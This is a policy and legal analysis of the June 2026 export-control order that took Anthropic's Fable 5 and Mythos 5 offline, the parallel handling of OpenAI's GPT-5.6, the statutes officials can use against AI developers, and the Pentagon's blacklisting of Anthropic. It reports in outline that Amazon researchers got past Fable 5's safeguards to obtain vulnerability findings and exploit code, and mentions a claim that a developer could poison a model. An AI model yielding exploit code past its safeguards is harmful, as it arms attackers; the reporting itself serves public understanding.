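On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the administration that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

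By Friday morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff were discussing what to do. Amodei then had three calls with officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

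News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Freifeld reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The two reports are probably compatible, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the export rules cover but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern.

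Customers had no warning. Developers found that automated work had stopped halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Two accounts of one afternoon

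A senior White House official told Politico that officials turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. David Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. People close to Anthropic say officials never asked for cooperation. They say the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat.

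The reported times fit parts of both accounts. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter arrived, so officials evidently did not act as soon as it passed. However, a person close to Anthropic says officials first asked for Amodei at around noon. If so, they issued a binding order less than five and a half hours after first asking for him, and most of that time came after the ultimatum. Neither side disputes that officials wanted the models withdrawn or that Anthropic had not withdrawn them when the letter arrived.

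Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. The complaint is weak because the order's scheme was voluntary and did not yet exist.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had given the researchers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

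Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Over a hundred security specialists eventually signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the controls. The signatories included the chief executive of Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They wrote that, as they understood the research, other models could reproduce its results, but it is unclear how many of them had read the research.

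All this is good evidence that the researchers' results were not dangerous in themselves. But officials may have worried about what the bypass implied for the safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from accessing those abilities. If one team could bypass them within days of the launch, another might find a bypass that gives access to more of those abilities.

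Anthropic replied that the researchers had got only into the margin of safety it had created by deliberately setting the safeguards to block many harmless requests. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, but the company conceded that someone probably would eventually.

Officials have said little about how they assessed the risk. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Any evaluation prompted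 by Amazon's warning must have taken about a day at most.

CAISI's view is known mainly through Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to be taken offline within hours.

### Negotiation and restoration

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks ended with the controls still in place, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a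 chance to fix the problem, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

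He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic in his letter:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define what would count as a breach, and he offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

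Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier causes more false alarms during ordinary coding, and Fable 5 passes those blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

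Mythos 5 became available again only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access. Yet Lutnick wrote in a public post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that exports of either model no longer needed a licence. Anthropic was apparently still seeking officials' agreement after the legal requirement had ended.

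### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Before the dispute with Anthropic was over, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Even so, Lutnick called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned the company not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder, citing The Information.

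The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations took part. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it was limiting the release at the government's request, but that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people defending computer systems.

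CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), dated 8 July, reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, which took place on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

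### Did officials treat the two companies alike?

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| What they used | A binding order with penalties | A request |
| Immediate effect | Both models offline for all users | Preview for about 20 organisations |
| Limited access | 26 June, Mythos 5 only, over 100 organisations | 26 June |
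| General access | 1 July, Fable 5 only | 9 July |
| Known terms | Three broad commitments and a new classifier | "Many changes", not described |

Officials seem to have applied a roughly consistent rule about which models to worry about. On 13 June, before the public knew of any request to OpenAI, an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 appears to have been at that level. OpenAI reported that it was competitive with the April version of Mythos on a test of exploiting software flaws, and Roytburg and Nolan put it slightly behind Mythos 5.

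A rule based on a model's underlying ability would also explain why officials did not restrict GPT-5.5, although that model could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. But "Mythos level" is a comparison with one company's product, and officials gave no score that other developers could use to tell whether their models had reached it.

Officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, since Anthropic got an order and a total shutdown while OpenAI got a request. This might be justified because Fable 5 was already public when Amazon reported a way past its safeguards, and because OpenAI agreed to what officials asked. Nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused, which would be the best evidence of whether they held a grudge against Anthropic. The dates count against a plan to favour OpenAI, since Fable 5 became publicly available again eight days before GPT-5.6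 was released to the public.

### Alarm, improvisation or hostility

Some officials were clearly hostile to Anthropic. One told Axios that everybody had called the company a bad actor, that some colleagues had wanted to give it a chance, and that "They screwed us." Axios also reported that Anthropic irritated the administration by enlisting a security expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might end with an "attitude fix". An official may reasonably distrust a company that dismisses a security warning, but the politics of the experts it consults have no bearing on whether its model is safe.

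Other evidence also suggests that the government was not acting on a grudge. The White House had taken the lead in improving relations with Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Sacks and a White House official both denied that the June order had anything to do with that dispute, though they would be expected to deny it. The lawsuit over the dispute is better evidence, because the Atlantic Council noted after Fable 5's return that the case was still under way. Anthropic evidently did not have to drop it to get its models back. The terms that are public all concern security.

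There is also good reason to think the alarm was real. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, other companies called too, and officials were already worried about who was using Mythos. Acting quickly can be justified in such a case, because other people may copy a bypass while officials gather evidence. One reported reason for alarm is harder to believe. Nolan relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Anthropic says the White House never raised this with it. If officials believed it, they had a strong reason to ask Anthropic, which kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days and could have searched it for signs of an attack.

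Improvisation is the best documented of the three explanations. Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The order also fitted the problem badly. Amazon's warning was about Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to selected partners. He cut off users in allied countries and Anthropic's foreign staff as well.

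Officials also gave different reasons at different times. They cited the bypass, the risk of foreign military use and Anthropic's lack of seriousness. In an Axios report quoted by Transformer, one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Shifting reasons can be a sign of a pretext, but we would also expect them if several offices were acting in a hurry without an agreed policy. OpenAI ran into similar confusion when Lutnick demanded more sign-offs.

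Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said at the time that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Later evidence favours a less dramatic explanation, that officials were probably alarmed, had no procedure to follow, and trusted Anthropic less than they would have trusted a company they got on with. No public evidence shows that they invented the danger, but their distrust may help explain why they went from phone calls to an order in one afternoon.

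### Was this a licensing system?

After the reports about GPT-5.6, a White House official denied that companies need government permission to release models, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Sacks also denied that the controls on Anthropic were an attempt to control the wider industry.

OpenAI, however, said it had received a green light from the government. Lutnick himself had written a week earlier that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the path in the June order, which is supposed to be voluntary. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime".

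The White House was right that the executive order did not require OpenAI to wait. But any developer deciding what to do that July could see that Anthropic had declined to withdraw its models and lost them the same night, while OpenAI had agreed to a limited release and launched 13 days later. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of the summer of 2026 for models at the level of Mythos, but an exaggeration for AI models in general, since officials said less capable ones did not concern them in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to write down a review process, which suggests they feared unpredictable oversight more than oversight itself.

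### What is still secret, and later releases

Much of the evidence that could settle these arguments is not public, including Amazon's full report, the NSA and CAISI assessments, and the changes OpenAI made. Officials have a good reason to withhold the details of the bypass, because those details could help people repeat it. It is harder to see how attackers would benefit from knowing which other models officials had compared with Fable 5, or what standard Anthropic had to meet to get the model back.

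Altman expected OpenAI's next release to go more smoothly because the company now understood the process. But officials had still not published their framework in mid-October, so outsiders have had little chance to learn the process. That month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would affect the British institute that tested Fable 5 before its launch. While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials have set the same conditions for every company that has released a frontier model since.

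## The legal powers that turn a finding into a restriction

A test result has no legal force of its own. If the NSA concluded that a new model could shut down a power grid, the developer could go on selling it until an official used a separate legal power to stop the sales. Congress wrote most of these powers for other problems, such as wartime shortages and foreign spying. The powers differ widely in how much an official has to prove and in whether the company can get a judge to examine the proof.

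### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Secretary controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. A company can normally check a public list to find out whether its product needs a licence. But BIS can also privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for something that was unrestricted the day before. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Lutnick's order of 12 June was one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The piece draws on the text of the order, which Bloomberg published four days after it was issued.

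Commerce can send such a letter alone. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but according to Kessler in S&P Global, they do not have to approve these letters. Commerce therefore needs less agreement from other departments to require a licence than to grant one.

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One is section 744.22(b), a regulation on military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets officials require a licence if they find an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the intelligence branches of certain countries' armed forces, including those of China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern, but knows of no precedent for using such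 a ground to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

The other ground is section 4817 of title 50, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce can place "interim controls" on them by informing one company that it needs a licence. However, the text on FindLaw applies to technology that the government has already identified through a process that involves several departments and public comment. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from four House members, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and what entitled him to bypass it. Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for urgent cases, but it would have to account for the reference to technology already identified. An export-control expert cited by the Miami Herald believed that the department had never used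 this power.

A letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes effect when the company receives it, so the company gets no warning. Section 744.22 does not require BIS to give detailed reasons or to reconsider by a certain date. The company then needs a licence to supply anyone the letter covers, and BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

Lutnick avoided that presumption on 26 June by amending his order to exempt the approved users of Mythos 5. According to Axios, he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Mayer Brown reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations. Anthropic got its first relief through a negotiated exception, without the interagency review that a licence application would have involved.

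### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order depended on the idea that a company exports an AI model when it lets a foreigner use it. Part of the idea is well established. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

The export-control rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees best, if they handle the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. He also warns that cutting off these employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But ordinary users send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and get back an answer, without ever receiving the weights.

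For years BIS treated this kind of remote use as a service outside its control. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that are still on the agency's website. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) therefore describes the order as extending control from transfers of technology to its mere use.

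In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about a power an agency already claims.

One possible answer for Commerce is that access to a model can transfer some of its abilities through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the first model's answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which is also possible and which the rules do not treat as a release.

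Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. This seems the better argument, because users do receive the answers, but it supports a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use. Rozenshtein notes that to justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. The legality of the order would then depend on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which the government and Anthropic disputed. Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter, which covered the models as a whole.

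Even if use of a model is an export, the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. The power is also much less useful against a company that has published its model's weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control of a model once its weights are published. Officials can have a model switched off only if its developer is still able to do so, so developers that keep their models on their own servers are the most exposed.

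### Limits on review of export controls

Congress largely exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the act's requirements for public comment and hearings and from its chapter on judicial review.

That chapter provides for arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a court checks that an agency gave adequate reasons, considered the evidence and treated like cases alike. A company that suspects targeted enforcement would most want to make this kind of argument, because it could show the judge that a rival's equally capable model was still on sale, and the agency would have to explain why. To challenge an export-control letter, the company has to find another route to court.

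Congress had put a similar exemption in the previous export statute, under which licensing decisions were "final and unreviewable", according to ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. Civil penalties are an exception, because Commerce must offer a hearing before imposing them. So if Anthropic had ignored the letter, Commerce would have had to offer it a hearing before fining it, although the company had no right to one before the letter shut down its models.

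A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that officials had exceeded those powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful, and Commerce can claim the same authority again.

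### The two supply-chain statutes

Officials can also keep a company's products out of government systems under two statutes, which Congress passed mainly to let agencies refuse equipment that a hostile party might have tampered with. The Pentagon can use either statute, but the two give the company very different rights.

Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, the Secretary of Defense or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force decides whether to exclude a supplier. The secretary must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The risk must be that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert a national security system. A high score on a hacking test is not obviously evidence of that risk, since a model can be very good at hacking without anyone having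 tampered with it.

The secretary has to notify congressional committees but does not have to hear from the company first. The company can lose contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, including work for private contractors that the Pentagon tells to drop it, but it keeps its right to sell to everyone else.

The secretary can also restrict disclosure of his reasons if he finds that revealing them would be more dangerous than withholding them. If he does, the law bars review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". A bid protest is a challenge to how an agency awarded a contract, and lawyers can read the sentence as barring only those challenges or every suit. On either reading, an official with weak reasons can make court review less likely by keeping those reasons secret.

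Congress weakened the Pentagon's internal checks in December 2024, about 14 months before the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Until then, the defence secretary needed a joint recommendation from the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on an assessment by its intelligence chief that the risk was significant. Now he need only consult "procurement or other relevant officials", and nobody else in the department has to agree with him. He must still summarise a risk assessment for Congress.

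The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is available to the head of any executive agency. It still requires both a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers and a written determination much like the Pentagon's. Its definition of risk is wider in one respect, because it covers sabotage or data theft by "any person", not only an adversary.

The agency must tell the company about the recommendation and, as far as security allows, the information behind it. The company then has 30 days to reply, and the agency head must consider the reply before deciding. In an urgent case, the agency head can act first and give notice as soon as practicable, but must then consider the company's response and change the decision if the response warrants it. The agency head must also review every decision once a year. If the decision goes against the company, the agency can exclude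 it from a single purchase or a whole class of information technology purchases, including cloud services.

Under section 1327 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the company has 60 days to challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges can overturn the decision if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional or lacking substantial support in the record. The government may show classified evidence to the judges alone, which makes it hard for the company to rebut, but a judge still sees it. Section 1327 gives a company more protection against losing some federal contracts than the export statute gives it against losing all its foreign customers.

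### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a way to make companies supply things. The President, usually acting through an agency, can require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before other work if he finds this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. He can also demand information, and Biden used this power in his October 2023 order to make developers report the results of their safety tests.

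The act is badly suited to taking a model off the market. To control the general distribution of a product to civilians, the President must find that the product is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. A model that runs on a developer's servers might be scarce if computing power is short, but being dangerous would not make it scarce. Ball and Frazier found no clear basis for compulsory testing in this act or any other.

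A company learns of an order when the order arrives, and it loses some control over whom it serves first or what it can keep to itself. Wilfully refusing a priority order can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Congress exempted regulations under the act from the usual rulemaking procedures, but it kept judicial review, which it removed for export controls. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically.

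### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the President broad control over foreign transactions. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and report to Congress. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, then carries out many of the restrictions.

This power suits AI models better than export controls do in one way. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review, so officials would not need to argue that remote use transfers technology. But OFAC has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The existing emergency over information technology, declared in Executive Order 13873, mainly targets products coming into the country, so it may not help much.

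Congress also barred the President from using these powers to restrict "informational materials", a limit known as the Berman Amendment. A developer could argue that a model's answers are such materials, as Legion did in its suit. Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack, but the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited forbids him to control technology described in the subsection of the emergency statute that contains the amendment. If the argument about a model's answers is right, it would also undermine one of his two legal grounds.

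A company generally gets no warning of sanctions. They could cut it off from customers in a whole country or from particular foreign organisations, but the powers behind them do not let officials simply ban domestic sales between Americans. The national emergency behind the sanctions lapses after a year unless the President renews it, as presidents routinely do. Courts can review OFAC's decisions, although the government may again show a judge classified evidence in private.

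### Procurement conditions

The government is also a customer, and it needs no special statute to stop buying. An agency can require a model to pass a test before it considers an offer, or write contract terms on how the model must behave. Most federal contracts also let the contracting officer end them by written notice for the government's convenience, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The company can usually recover its costs for work already done, but not the profits it expected from the rest.

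Procurement is an easy place to hide favouritism, because an official can write a test requirement that suits one company's model. A rival can file a bid protest with the GAO or the Court of Federal Claims and argue that the requirement restricts competition without good reason. It is harder for a company to challenge an agency's decision that it no longer needs the company's product. The company directly loses only government business, but it may also lose private customers who want to sell to the government.

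### How a request becomes hard to refuse

Officials who hold these powers may not need to use them. Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a release by 14 days, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that refusing will bring an order lasting 90 days. The expected delay from refusing is 0.2 × 90, or 18 days, so the developer does better to agree, even though it thinks officials probably wouldn't issue the order.

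The threatened order's legal weakness matters little if nobody can get it overturned quickly. If the developer were sure that a court would strike down the order after 45 days, the expected loss from refusing would fall to nine days, and the developer would do better to refuse. This calculation leaves out the goodwill a company earns by agreeing and the other ways officials could cause it trouble, both of which make refusal less attractive.

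OpenAI faced a choice of this kind over GPT-5.6, with Anthropic's models already offline. Kessler's remark in July about the tools available to BIS gave other developers reason to expect the same. CEPA, a think tank, has acknowledged that "voluntary" frameworks may need coercive power behind them. That is a fair point, because a request that every company can ignore without consequence will not stop a dangerous release. But when a request is backed by coercion, a company's consent is poor evidence that it thought the request was justified.

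The officials in charge of the voluntary scheme are unusually well placed to apply such pressure. A developer negotiating a release date may be dealing with several people who could punish it for refusing. The Treasury Secretary's department administers sanctions, the Secretary of War can exclude suppliers under either supply-chain statute, and the Commerce Secretary, whom they consult, controls exports.

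A company that agrees to a government request usually has nothing to appeal, because courts generally review an agency's final decisions and the only formal decision here is the company's own. The agency may not have written a letter or finding that a judge could check against the evidence. If the company sues anyway, the government can answer that it only made a request. A developer that wants approval for its next model also has a strong reason to call the process cooperative, even if it privately disagrees.

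### Government by chokepoint

Shortly before the export-control order, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath gave a broader account of this kind of power in Just Security. He borrowed the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how powerful states control others' access to crucial points in economic and information networks. Heath argues that the second Trump administration has organised much of its work around such points "to reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules", and he calls the result the Chokepoint State.

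On his account, the administration relies on discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and the courts where it can. When it lacks the legal power to compel companies, it allies with those that expect to gain. He compares Executive Order 14409 to the administration's Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal money in exchange for new obligations. That deal was also voluntary on paper, but the government controlled grants and visas that universities needed.

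Access to frontier models could work in the same way, with leading developers and officials choosing the trusted partners together. Heath therefore expects that simply making the scheme mandatory would entrench the leading companies further, and he does not think it is the answer. As evidence of what was coming, he cites a law firm that urged its clients to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. This is weak evidence of patronage, since lawyers give similar advice about almost any new programme, but it does show that a list without criteria rewards access to officials.

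Events soon supported part of Heath's argument, since within a month Lutnick was deciding by letter which organisations could use Mythos 5. Heath also predicted that courts would immediately obstruct any compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. But Lutnick found a statute arguably connected to the problem, and he lifted his order before any court ruled on it. The alliance Heath described between officials and the biggest developers also matches events only loosely, because the first company to suffer was one of the biggest, and OpenAI objected to making its own arrangement permanent.

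The case for flexible powers is that a danger can arise before Congress has written a law to address it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS regularly uses private letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing public rules. A public comment period could give those buyers months to stock up. The same article points out that one-off orders may be Commerce's only option if the government is unwilling to write broader AI safety rules.

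William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that it is hard to decide how strict controls should be. In his view, weak controls let rivals gain military capabilities, while strict ones cost American companies revenue and push customers to develop or buy alternatives. He adds that leaks matter more now that China is a close competitor. If he is right, officials will sometimes have to make quick judgements that no statute could settle in advance.

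A need for speed does not justify denying a company a hearing after the emergency has passed. An opinion piece in Transformer called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the government had, but the government can act fast and still answer for its decision. Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, for example, an agency can exclude a supplier at once and hear its objections later. Commerce can also make general rules fairly quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing holding category for new technologies to publish a control on every model above certain technical parameters.

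The chip letters are also a limited precedent for what happened to Anthropic, because they typically concern particular buyers, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreigner in the world. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Flexible powers are easiest to defend as a temporary measure until there is a public rule, and each further private letter makes that defence less believable.

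### The powers compared

| Power | Notice to the company | Written reasons | Time limit | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | The letter itself | No detailed reasons required | None | No ordinary review; a company can claim a breach of the Constitution or of the statute's limits |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | None required in advance | Written determination, which may be classified | None | Barred, at least in bid protests, if the Pentagon restricts disclosure |
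| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | 30 days to reply, after the event if urgent | Written determination, which may be classified | Annual review; the power expires at the end of 2033 | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Defense Production Act | The order itself | A finding tied to national defence | Congress must renew most of the act | Available against agency orders |
| Emergency economic powers | Generally none in advance | A declaration of emergency | One year, renewable | Available, with classified evidence shown to the judge alone |
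| Procurement conditions | Published terms or a termination notice | Few for ending a contract | The length of the contract | Bid protests and contract claims |
| Informal request | Whatever officials choose to give | None | None | Usually no decision to challenge |

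## What courts can check: the Anthropic blacklisting cases

Legion's lawsuit over the June order ended without a ruling, so the best guide to how judges would treat a misused test is a pair of cases about the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic in early 2026. No model test was involved; officials cut Anthropic off from government work after a dispute over contract terms. But these are the cases in which US courts have most fully examined an AI company's claim that officials punished it for what it said, and the two courts reached opposite results.

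### From contract terms to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what went wrong. Anthropic allowed military users to do some things it forbids the public to do, such as offensive hacking, but its terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

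That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. For three months he and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts of the contract language. Both sides also argued their case in public, and in January Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on both uses.

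On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation in his own post. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

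Hegseth then made formal findings under both supply-chain statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit can review a decision under section 4713. It filed both on 9 March, and Lin took the case covering section 3252 and the two social media posts.

### The Pentagon's evidence

Lin ruled without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, the official negotiating the contract. He dated it 2 March, three days after the posts, and warned in it that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

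Anthropic showed that once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, the company cannot see what users ask, alter Claude or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it. On 17 March Michael repeated his warning in a sworn declaration, but in another declaration a week later he dropped it and wrote only about the risk from updates.

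By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of its model. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic then differed from other developers only in that officials did not trust it, partly, they said, because it had criticized them in the press.

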